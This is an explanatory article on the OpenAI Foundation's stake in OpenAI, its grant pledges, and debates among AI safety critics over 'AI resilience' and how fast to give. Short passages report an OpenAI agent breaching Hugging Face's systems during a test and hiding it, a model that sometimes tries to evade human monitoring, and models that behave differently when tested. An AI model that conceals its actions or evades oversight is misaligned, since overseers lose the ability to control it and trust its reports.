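# What the AI safety community said about the OpenAI Foundation's philanthropic priorities

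## The OpenAI Foundation's money, programmes and critics

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and owns a large minority of the company's shares. On paper, those shares make it the richest nonprofit in the United States. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". Since then, people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have disagreed about whether AI resilience is safety work at all, how much the Foundation should give and to what, and whether a nonprofit so close to OpenAI can ever act against the company's interests.

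### How a nonprofit came to own a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Donations could not cover the cost of training ever larger models, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control, and the investors accepted a cap on their profits. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI ended that arrangement when it completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as returns for its owners. The profit caps disappeared, and every owner now holds ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company after the deal, Microsoft held roughly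 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion, which puts the whole company at $500 billion.

The Foundation alone holds special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the company and replace any of them at any time, and it would keep these rights even if its share shrank. Most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board.

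The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contract that entitles it to more shares later. The warrant pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, so it adds nothing to the grant budget of the next few years. The further the price exceeds that mark, the more shares the Foundation receives. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 price would value the company at $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime.

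In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presented the arrangement as a way to tie charity to commercial success, so that the nonprofit has more to spend the better the company does. The Foundation also has less to spend if the company does badly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) pointed out that most of the Foundation's wealth is a paper stake in one business, not cash it can hand out. Some nonprofit leaders want it to diversify in case AI valuations fall.

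### What the stake is worth now

The 26% figure is the Foundation's stake on one day in October 2025. OpenAI has since sold many new shares, and each sale leaves existing holders with a smaller fraction of a larger whole.

In February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion". That is at least 24.7% of the company before the investment. By 31 March the round had grown to $122 billion, and OpenAI (2026) gave the valuation, including the new money, as $852 billion. A stake of $180 billion is 21% of that. If the Foundation still had its full 26% in February, its stake was worth $190 billion and its share after the round was 22%. The 21% that these figures imply is therefore the result of ordinary dilution, not a mistake by the press.

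Investors had promised the $122 billion but had not yet paid all of it. Amazon had promised $50 billion of that but was putting up only $15 billion at first, according to Peers, in *OpenAI’s Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021*. If investors receive their shares only as they pay, the Foundation's percentage falls in steps and was still somewhat above 21 or 22% in the spring.

OpenAI's latest reported valuation is $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Selling $11 billion of shares at that price reduces the Foundation's stake by only about a fifth of a percentage point. The stake was worth roughly $260 billion to $275 billion in November 2026, about double its value at the recapitalization. This estimate accounts only for the funding rounds. Shares issued to employees, or any the Foundation has sold, would lower it, and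 OpenAI's account of its structure gives no percentage later than the original 26%.

On 4 December 2026, the press reported a different figure, $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides it into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The Chinese technology news site TMTPost gave the same total in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* and credited the Foundation's latest tax filing. Both are short secondhand reports, so the total is provisional until someone checks it against the filing. Even if the total is exact, the $130 billion and $180 billion figures count only shares, so they are comparable to the $140.2 billion, not the $167 billion.

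### No duty to spend it

Most large American grantmakers must distribute about 5% of their assets every year, but the OpenAI Foundation does not have to. Congress created this requirement in 1969 for private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. Donors take a tax deduction when they give, and without a minimum the foundation could hold the money for decades. The law sets no minimum for public charities, a separate class that includes hospitals, universities and aid organizations, on the assumption that they spend what they raise on their own work and answer to many supporters.

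OpenAI started as a laboratory funded by donations, and its nonprofit is still a public charity despite the word "Foundation" in its name, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy explained. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2024 is consistent with that status. It used the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, a form whose heading excludes private foundations.

A 5% rule would have required $6.5 billion a year based on the original $130 billion, and about $13 billion based on the November 2026 estimate. The rule is a fair benchmark for critics to use, but the comparison is slightly inexact. The same body of law generally bars a private foundation from holding more than a fifth of a company's voting stock, so a private foundation could hardly have ended up in the OpenAI Foundation's position.

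### Pledges, approvals and payments

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit gave away very little. Its grants for 2024 totaled $7.5 million, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, citing Bloomberg. In 2025 it opened the People-First AI Fund, a $50 million fund for community nonprofits. A temporary commission of nonprofit leaders, which OpenAI had convened while it considered its restructuring, had recommended the fund. In December 2025 the Foundation announced the first $40.5 million from the fund, as unrestricted grants to more than 200 organizations. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, was to receive $450,000. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the standard ones for charities.

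The $25 billion pledge came with the recapitalization. Taylor named the two causes but gave no dates and did not say how the money would be divided between them. OpenAI later declined to give the Chronicle a timeline.

On 24 March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. The sum includes early spending on the $25 billion pledge, so the two pledges overlap. The headline of the Associated Press report, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), mentioned only jobs.

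Taylor's note also named the people in charge. Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the large funder Coefficient Giving, took over life sciences. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over AI resilience, which covers children's use of AI, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, was to lead work on AI for charities and civil society. The jobs programme had no named head yet, and the board was still looking for an executive director.

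The Foundation then began to announce sums for individual programmes, starting in April with Alzheimer's disease. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced health grants. One grantee, OpenADMET, will build open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies normally keep confidential. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes the second round of community grants, which went to legal aid offices, arts groups and local newsrooms in 35 states and Washington, D.C. Recipients may use any company's AI tools, or none.

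In the table, "pledged" means the Foundation has announced an amount, whether or not it has acted on the pledge since. "Approved" means it has chosen recipients, and "paid" means a source reports that the money was given.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.5 million | All grants that year | Paid |
| 2025 | $50 million | First People-First AI Fund | Pledged |
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | Pledged, no timetable |
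| December 2025 | $40.5 million | First grants from the 2025 fund, to more than 200 nonprofits | Approved; EconoTimes reports about $41 million in grants for all of 2025 |
| 24 March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Four programme areas, over one year | Pledged; overlaps with the $25 billion |
| April 2026 | $100 million | Alzheimer's research | Pledged |
| May 2026 | $250 million | "Economic futures": AI's effects on work and the economy | Pledged |
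| June 2026 | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Pledged; the Foundation was still finalizing the grants |
| September 2026 | More than $125 million | Public datasets for health research | Approved |
| October 2026 | $50 million | Second People-First AI Fund, to 163 nonprofits | Approved |
| About April to early December 2026 | $1 billion | All grant commitments, as TMTPost reports them | Approved; several hundred million dollars of it paid |

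TMTPost appears to attribute the figure in the last row to the tax filing, but a filing for 2025 cannot contain grants from 2026. The Foundation's spokesperson, whom the same item cites on another point, is a more likely source. The item's "past eight months", counted back from 4 December, began in early April, shortly after Taylor's note. If the figure is right, the Foundation had committed all of the promised $1 billion more than three months before the end of the year allotted to it, though it had not yet paid all of it out. The programmes announced from April to October total only about $655 million, so a good part of the $1 billion would have to be in grants outside those announcements.

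### Who the critics are

Most of the people whose reactions are covered here belong to a loose community worried that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long, widely read newsletter covering AI news week by week. Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep their promises. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that began as a student movement and now campaigns for AI legislation. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer, founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which applies legal expertise to the same concerns. David Manheim researches policy on large-scale risks, including those from AI and biology.

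Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money.

These critics are not a unified group. Mowshowitz writes for himself, while Encode and The Midas Project campaign for particular concessions. A post on either forum represents only its author's view, and the replies often dispute it.

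A separate group of critics comes from mainstream philanthropy. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits, labour advocates and civil-rights groups, formed when OpenAI was considering ending nonprofit control. Its members have focused on whether charitable assets stay in public hands and reach communities. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grantmaker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount". Other observers described OpenAI's $2 million programme of research on AI harms, introduced in late 2025, as "grantwashing".

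Both groups distrust the Foundation's closeness to the company, but they would spend its money differently. PICO California, a member of the coalition, wants more community grants of the kind it received. Such grants would do little for critics mainly concerned with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than people.

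## Does "AI resilience" count as AI safety spending?

When Taylor announced the $25 billion pledge in October 2025, he described its second cause as "practical technical solutions for AI resilience". He compared AI to the internet, which had needed a security industry to protect hospitals, banks and power grids as it spread, and he expected AI to need something similar. He also gave a very broad definition of resilience, saying it was about "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks".

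Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defined AI resilience even more broadly that week. In his summary of a public question-and-answer session, he said it included everything that could help society through a "successful transition to a post-AGI world", such as work on technical safety, economic impact and cybersecurity, "and much more". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Under Altman's definition, a grant to retrain accountants and a grant to study deception in language models would both count as AI resilience.

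### Mowshowitz's objection to both causes

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz called curing diseases, one of the Foundation's two causes, worthy but "highly off mission", the mission being to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He expected the health money to go first to developing and spreading medical uses of AI, and to scientists who would use AI in their research. He was happy to see that happen but didn't think it would help AGI go well.

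The Foundation reads its mission differently. Its job posting for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* gives the Foundation two tasks: using AI to solve humanity's hardest problems, and preparing society for the new ones that AI brings. On the wording alone, the Foundation has the better case, since a cure found with AI is a benefit of AI. Mowshowitz's objection depends on the view that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and prevent those benefits, in which case better drug data would not matter much. Someone who thinks that outcome unlikely has little reason to call health spending a diversion.

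He assumed a resilience budget of about $12 billion, half of the pledge, though the Foundation has never published a split. He granted that some of this could be useful safety work. But he wrote that Altman's description would also let the money support an ordinary, ineffective charity, or one that mostly gives OpenAI's services to other nonprofits. The money could also go mainly to technical safety and become one of the most important charitable efforts in the world, or it could go to any mixture of these.

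His default guess was that the programme would mostly address "mundane safety", his term for preventing ordinary harms from present systems, or fall short even of that. It might improve the near future, perhaps a good deal, while doing little about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability).

Mowshowitz accepts reducing ordinary risks and using several layers of defence that each catch what the others miss, but he objects to relying on these measures. He tells anyone who intends to make society resilient and trusts that things will then work out, "you have no plan". A more precise programme would not answer this objection, because the Foundation could publish every grant and still be preparing for the wrong disaster. However, Altman had included technical safety on his list from the start, so the Foundation had never proposed to rely on resilience in the narrow sense alone.

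Whitmer judged the same words more favorably in an interview on 4 November 2025. He thought technical solutions for AI resilience were at least closer to the mission than the goals in the company's first offer, the December 2024 plan, which would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder making general charitable grants. This does not really contradict Mowshowitz, who was comparing the pledge with what he thinks the mission demands.

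### What Zaremba proposed in June 2026

The definition became more specific in March 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation listed children's use of AI, biosecurity and model safety. Commenting on the appointments, Altman said it was critical that the world's idea of safety "include a resilience-style approach" and credited Zaremba with many ideas for "a new kind of AI safety" (Business Today, 2026). Altman, at least, regards resilience as safety work, though he uses "safety" more broadly than the critics do.

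Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, published on 1 June, added cybersecurity and described four areas:

- **Biosecurity.** AI could make it easier to design dangerous pathogens. Zaremba wants defences that work against any germ, such as indoor air cleaning, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks, along with tighter control over the materials and expertise that an attacker would need.
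- **Cybersecurity.** Large companies can pay for their own protection. The Foundation expects to concentrate on important organizations that cannot, and to prepare for the new security problems that AGI would bring.
- **AI model safety.** This area covers how the systems themselves behave. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and further progress in alignment research.
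- **Young people.** The Foundation will begin with independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships, which could then inform product standards and school policies.

In a footnote, Zaremba counts AI's economic effects as part of the "broader AI resilience agenda" but says the Foundation is handling them as a separate programme because the economic transition is so large.

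Zaremba justifies the approach with the history of fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders after Thomas Edison's first Manhattan power station opened in 1882. Insulation, circuit breakers, a national electrical code and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories later made it safe. Zaremba argues that AI needs the same kind of layered protection, but within years instead of decades or millennia.

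Zaremba then revises the early OpenAI team's belief that good outcomes depended primarily on solving alignment. He writes that alignment is still critical and "central to our work", but "only one part of the puzzle".

He was blunter in an interview. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, quotes him as saying that "there is no way to align fire", that the same goes for electricity, and that people must be "resilient to the outcomes". Zaremba did not say that AI is also impossible to align, and his essay, which came out as Heath was preparing the interview for publication, commits the Foundation to alignment research. He also told Heath that even if OpenAI made the safest models in the world, people could still lose their jobs, which suggests he was making a more modest point. That point is true, and few alignment researchers would dispute it. Heath, however, inferred from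 the word "resilience" that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and as something for society to withstand.

### How far the fire analogy goes

The comparison with fire works best for harm that comes from many separate events, each of them survivable. A burned city could rebuild in brick, and the lessons would help against the next fire because fire behaves the same way every time. Much of the programme concerns roughly this kind of harm. For example, if criminals use AI to break into one water utility, the others can fix the same flaw.

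A system that might escape its developers' control is a harder case. Unlike a fire, it could adapt to the safeguards around it, and the worst accident might leave nobody able to write safety rules afterwards. The electrical analogy has a related weakness. Underwriters Laboratories could certify a cable because a cable behaves the same in a laboratory as in a wall, but an AI model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently in use.

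Evidence on this arrived within weeks of the essay. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached the AI platform Hugging Face's systems during a test and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). In September OpenAI released a more capable model, Astra, and acknowledged that it can sometimes try to evade human monitoring. Both cases involve concealment, which has no counterpart in the history of fire or electricity.

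Yet the July breach fits Zaremba's pattern in one respect, because the people responsible began repairs after the accident. In August OpenAI said that it was slowing its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Such repairs depend on people noticing the failure and still being able to act, and neither is certain with a system much more capable than the one in July.

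Taylor's earlier comparison with internet security fits the problem better, since hackers study defences and work around them. It is also less reassuring, because the internet is still not secure after decades of effort.

The biosecurity and cybersecurity areas are still relevant to the critics' main fear. Clean indoor air would slow a pandemic whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI had engineered it, and well-defended computers would give an escaped model fewer machines to run on. This is a good reason to count such grants as safety spending even in the critics' narrower sense. But these grants would limit the damage only after alignment had failed, and a sufficiently capable system would look for whatever gaps remained. Only the model safety area is meant to prevent that failure. In discussing that area, Zaremba drops the fire analogy and warns of models that deceive people or pursue "goals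 beyond their design".

### What the announced sums show

Mowshowitz's guess was about where most of the money would go, and there is little evidence about that. As a description of the programme's stated areas, it was too pessimistic, because engineered pandemics and the loss of control over AI models are not mundane harms. The young people's area fits his guess well, and cybersecurity fits it partly. Zaremba also says that the Foundation chose all four areas for their "large, near-term risks and immediate impact", which fits the guess because that criterion favours present systems over future ones.

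The programmes announced from April to October 2026 and the first community fund add up to about $705 million. The AI resilience grants that Zaremba said the Foundation was finalizing in June account for more than $130 million of that, or 18%.

That percentage is rough because several of the sums are minimums, the total mixes programme budgets with grants to chosen recipients, and the first community fund predates the current programmes. The Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation in October 2026 to improve city services. Including it would raise the total, but it is unclear how the two funders divide the cost.

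A larger uncertainty is that the Foundation has approved grants without announcing what they are for. TMTPost reported $1 billion of approved commitments, roughly $345 million more than the sums announced in 2026. The gap could be smaller, because several of those sums are minimums and the comparison omits the Rockefeller partnership. It could also be larger, if the Foundation has not yet approved everything it pledged. Some or all of the unexplained money could be for resilience.

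| Assumption | Resilience | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced sums only | $130 million | $705 million | 18% |
| Announced sums, with economic futures counted as resilience | $380 million | $705 million | 54% |
| $1 billion approved, none of the unexplained $345 million for resilience | $130 million | $1 billion | 13% |
| $1 billion approved, all of the unexplained $345 million for resilience | $475 million | $1 billion | 48% |

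The 54% follows from Zaremba's footnote and Altman's original description, but it is a poor measure of safety in the critics' sense, because research on jobs and wages does nothing to keep a model under control. Health, the other half of the $25 billion pledge, has received about $225 million in announced commitments, for Alzheimer's research and public datasets. Resilience therefore accounts for 37% of the two together, somewhat less than the even split Mowshowitz assumed. Its $130 million is also only about 1% of the $12 billion he presumed.

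### Unnamed grantees and a first grantmaker

In June, Zaremba promised that the Foundation would share its resilience grants publicly "soon". Six months later, it does not appear to have published a list of recipients or said how much went to model safety. By contrast, it named all 163 recipients of its second community fund when it announced the awards. Without similar information on the resilience grants, outsiders cannot tell whether the $130 million went mostly to alignment research, air filters or studies of teenagers and chatbots.

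The Foundation's job posting for its first grantmaker in AI model safety is the most detailed public evidence of its plans in that area. The posting defines model safety as technical work to understand and improve how models behave. This includes independent testing, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws), and research on how to interpret, align and control AI systems. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Control research looks for ways to prevent harm even if a model has bad aims. Critics who want more alignment spending would recognize most of this work as part of their field.

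The person hired will investigate possible grants, make recommendations to the board and help develop the strategy. The Foundation also wants someone who can identify organizations that ought to exist and find people to start them. It offers $220,000 to $300,000 a year and asks for at least three years' experience in AI safety. For now, the person will report to Lennart Heim, the Director of AI Resources. The Foundation calls the job "an early, zero-to-one role", so when it wrote the posting it had not yet built a specialist grantmaking staff for the area that matters most to Mowshowitz.

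In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was joining the board that will receive those recommendations.

To address the same problem, Heim's team plans to give grantees reliable access to AI for their own work, in addition to money. In another posting, the OpenAI Foundation describes this as "rethinking AI resilience itself", on the theory that AI can speed up biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety. If the theory is right, the dollar figures understate the support. Relying on this access also makes safety research more dependent on the systems it studies, and critics worry that such arrangements could send grant money back to OpenAI.

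The nonprofit has funded some alignment research before. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a grants database, lists several awards for research on "superalignment", the alignment of systems smarter than people. They include $950,000 each for the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University. The entry dates both grants to 2025, but they were probably made earlier, because the first community awards account for nearly all of the nonprofit's grants for that year.

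Mowshowitz does not seem to have published an assessment of the June programme. In *Pick Your Poison*, an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* from around August 2026, he discussed the failures in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and why modest prudence may not be enough to make AGI safe. He was talking about the pace of AI development, not philanthropy, but the view is consistent with his earlier doubts about resilience as a plan.

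### The company's own safety and cyber spending

OpenAI the company also funds outside safety work, and that money is easily mistaken for the Foundation's. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million commitment from the company to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The company made the announcement in its own name and did not mention the Foundation.

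UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* likewise lists "OpenAI" as the contributor of £5.6 million out of £27 million. Reviewers chose the first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. One is an attempt by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to build an AI system that is safe by design. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection.

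The whole fund is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. If the Foundation had divided its $130 million equally among the four resilience areas, model safety would have received nearly as much, though nothing published suggests an equal division.

OpenAI's argument for this grant is one of the better arguments for the Foundation to fund alignment heavily. The company says that today's main methods may stop working as AI advances, so outside researchers should explore ideas that don't fit any one lab's plans. In the same announcement, it lists "AI resilience" as a separate need, alongside gradual deployment and wider access to AI. Zaremba instead treats alignment as part of resilience.

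The company also started a safety fellowship for outside researchers in April 2026. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that the fellowship's priorities include severe misuse and oversight of AI agents.

OpenAI, the company, then made a much larger commitment on 3 September. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion to help organizations that run essential services defend their computers. The amount equals the Foundation's one-year pledge, and the purpose closely resembles Zaremba's cybersecurity area. The first intended beneficiaries include water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

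But the company is making this commitment, and much of it consists of subsidized access to its own cybersecurity models, along with training, technical support and partnerships. The discounts may well make a utility safer, but they are not grants from the Foundation and do not count towards the $25 billion.

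## The March 2026 pledge of $1 billion and the calls for more

Within a day of Taylor's pledge of at least $1 billion, David Manheim (2026) argued in *$1 billion is not enough* that the Foundation should give away tens of billions of dollars a year. He took OpenAI's mission and its forecasts about AI as given and asked how a charity that accepted them would spend its money. He did not endorse the recapitalization.

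Manheim put the Foundation's stake at 27% of the company, but it held 26% at the recapitalization and Microsoft held 27%. He valued the stake at well over $150 billion, less than OpenAI's own February figure. Even on his valuation, the pledge was only 0.7% of the Foundation's wealth. The payout requirement, if it applied, would be about $7.5 billion a year.

### Three futures for the company

Manheim considers three ways the company's fortunes could go and finds a reason to give faster in each.

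- **Steady growth.** AI keeps improving gradually, and the company's value climbs much faster than 5% a year. A foundation that gave away only 5% would grow richer every year and never use most of its money. Manheim thinks it should spend a large part of the gains, which he puts at tens of billions a year even with moderate growth.
- **Transformative AI.** OpenAI builds systems that remake the world, as it expects to do within about five years. The stake would be worth far more, but charity would matter far less, because AI itself would be ending poverty and curing cancer. Manheim therefore suggests planning to spend everything within a decade. For $150 billion, that means $15 billion a year before any growth.
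- **A fall in value.** The AI boom ends, or OpenAI falls behind its rivals. Manheim wants the Foundation to sell even more shares in this case, while the price is still high.

These three reasons to give money away soon vary in strength. The risk of a crash is a reason to sell shares, but the Foundation could put the proceeds into government bonds and take its time over the grants. Selling early would also make the Foundation a steadier funder. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' own valuations, so a crash could hit several funders at once. Steady growth is a reason to give more in total, but it doesn't determine when to give. Only the prospect of transformative AI makes delay harmful in itself, and that reason will persuade only people who expect such AI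 soon.

### Whether a new foundation can give that fast

Tobias Häberli, replying on the EA Forum, agreed that it would be bad if the Foundation were still giving less than 5% of its assets a year several years from now, but he did not think it had to reach 5% at once. He noted that Coefficient Giving had directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and that 2025 was the first year it passed $1 billion. He asked instead for ambitious public targets, perhaps 5% by 2028.

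Manheim answered that the Foundation was already in its second year. He said that while it hired its own staff, it could give through organizations that already had staff, such as GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. He called the 2028 target "insanely conservative" for a foundation whose assets might more than double every year.

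The two men's positions are closer than they seem. If $150 billion slightly more than doubled each year, it would reach about $700 billion by 2028, and 5% of that would be $35 billion a year. Manheim also said he would be satisfied if the Foundation gave away the promised $25 billion within two years.

Häberli's stronger objection was that Altman expects AGI soon but the other seven directors may not, and that a director who expects it later could reasonably accept slower giving. Manheim called this a really good point. He added that such directors should then be restraining Altman's ever larger bets on scaling, and that only very long timelines would justify the current pace.

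Later evidence suggests that an established funder can grow quickly. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient's giving rose by more than half in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation's reported $1 billion in approvals suggests that a new funder can also move quickly, though the total is not evidence of the quality of its giving.

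*$1 billion is not enough* appeared in a shorter form on LessWrong, where one commenter worried mainly about quality. The commenter agreed that $1 billion showed a lack of seriousness but thought it close to impossible to give away $10 billion productively. Data on what charities achieve are sparse and hard to compare. GiveWell and Coefficient took years to learn to judge charities, and a funder without that judgement cannot tell which experts to hire. Billions of dollars also attract fraud and mediocre work, which the commenter thought was a particularly serious danger in AI safety.

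Manheim replied that the Foundation had already hired Trefethen and could recruit others whose past grants are public. He thought Coefficient had grown slowly mostly because its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, did not want to spend faster. He was willing to accept losing up to 10% of the money to fraud and waste, because holding losses to 0.1% would take far more effort and time.

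He conceded, however, that nobody has a ready-made way to donate $25 billion well, and estimated that the Foundation could give $2 billion to $3 billion immediately by filling funding gaps at GiveWell and GiveDirectly. His larger sums depend on accepting less good per dollar. GiveWell's current standard is roughly $5,000 per life saved, and Manheim guessed that at $10,000 per life such organizations could use nearly $50 billion a year, which the commenter thought unlikely.

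A July 2026 gift from Coefficient Giving partly tests Manheim's claim that GiveWell had room for about another billion dollars. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, an EA Forum post, notes that the sum was about as large as everything GiveWell expected to grant that year. GiveWell had also lowered its funding bar in 2026, from eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to six. Manheim was therefore right, but a grant that only just clears the new bar does a quarter less good per dollar than one at the old bar. Coefficient has now filled much of that room, and a similar gift from the OpenAI Foundation would probably lower the bar further.

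### Giving now or waiting for growth

Michael Townsend, also on the EA Forum, objected that if OpenAI will grow so much, the Foundation should keep its shares. He asked whether grantees would prefer $100 today or $10,000 in six years, and thought many would wait. He added that if OpenAI builds AGI, the Foundation may be holding "humanity's endowment", and spending it early could be very costly.

Manheim replied that giving the money away would make little difference to a fund growing at that rate. A hundredfold rise turns $150 billion into $15 trillion, and he estimated that giving away $20 billion a year would reduce the eventual fund by about 13%. However, his 13% is $20 billion as a share of the original $150 billion. The actual reduction depends on when in the year the Foundation gives.

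A hundredfold rise over six years means the fund multiplies by about 2.15 each year. If the Foundation gives $20 billion at the start of each year, the first gift would otherwise have grown to $2 trillion by the end of the six years, the second to about $930 billion, and the last to $43 billion. Together, the six gifts reduce the final fund by $3.7 trillion. If the Foundation gives at the end of each year instead, the fund loses one less year of growth on each gift, and the reduction is $1.7 trillion.

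| Growth over six years | Timing of the $20 billion gifts | Total given | Left after six years | Reduction in the final fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold | No gifts | $0 | $15 trillion | None |
| Hundredfold | End of each year | $120 billion | $13.3 trillion | 11% |
| Hundredfold | Start of each year | $120 billion | $11.3 trillion | 25% |
| None | Either | $120 billion | $30 billion | 80% |

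So a fast-growing fund could easily afford the gifts, but this does not answer Townsend. Each dollar given early would reduce later giving by $14 to $31. At this growth rate, waiting a year does more good unless a dollar of charity loses more than 54% of its usefulness during that year.

Manheim's better reply is that the Foundation could never use $15 trillion well. If $20 billion is hard to give away, a sum hundreds of times larger will be much harder, and the last few trillion might do very little good. For the Foundation's stake to be worth that much, the company would also have to be worth more than $57 trillion. That is hard to imagine unless AI has transformed the economy, and Manheim expects charity to matter much less in that world.

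With no growth, the gifts use up most of the fund, but the Foundation loses nothing by making them early, since the $120 billion has gone to the grantees. So far, however, the share price has risen, which favours waiting. Shares that would have sold for $20 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion were worth roughly $29 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November.

These sums all assume that the Foundation can sell $20 billion of shares every year at the full valuation. It has little else to spend. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million. The spring funding round shows that buyers exist, but those investors were financing the company's growth. A foundation selling on this scale would compete with the company for the same investors.

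Manheim argues that if such sales made the price collapse, the price was a bubble. That doesn't necessarily follow, because even a sound private company may have few buyers for a very large block of shares in any one year. His claim that the Foundation has no duty to protect the value of employees' and investors' shares is stronger. The Foundation would also keep its special voting rights if it sold shares.

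### Who should pay for alignment

Manheim's choice of causes is unusual among people worried about AI. He argues that alignment research is the company's job, so the Foundation should demand that the company do it and should not need to fund it separately. The grants could then go to causes such as global health and poverty.

A financial argument also supports this division. If the Foundation pays for research the company would otherwise have paid for, most of the saving goes to the company's other owners, who hold nearly four-fifths of the shares.

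The argument is weaker for work that a company cannot credibly do on itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and given it $36 million in November 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Redwood's work clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". OpenAI's duty to align its own models also does not cover its competitors' models.

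OpenAI accepts part of this. When it paid for outside alignment research, it wrote that no single organization could ensure that AGI is safe and beneficial. The Foundation has not adopted Manheim's division. Zaremba wants its model safety work to "solidify humanity's control of the models we create".

The idea of spending the nonprofit's wealth on safety is older than the Foundation. In 2024, when OpenAI was planning to buy out the nonprofit's control, the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* discussed what the nonprofit should ask for. The episode's summary suggested that taking as much money as possible and making many AI safety grants could be the "best fall-back option". Host Rob Wiblin and Chan Loui, a UCLA expert on nonprofit law, both thought that control of a leading AI company was worth more to the mission than grants.

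Like Manheim, Wiblin wanted the nonprofit to move quickly. He argued that safety and governance research matters most while the technology is still developing, so it would be irresponsible for the nonprofit to accept shares it could not sell for decades. But he warned that foundations in this area struggle to give away more than a few billion dollars, because the fields they support can grow only so fast. Since the nonprofit kept formal control, it can direct the company to do alignment research, as Manheim wants, and still pay outsiders to do more.

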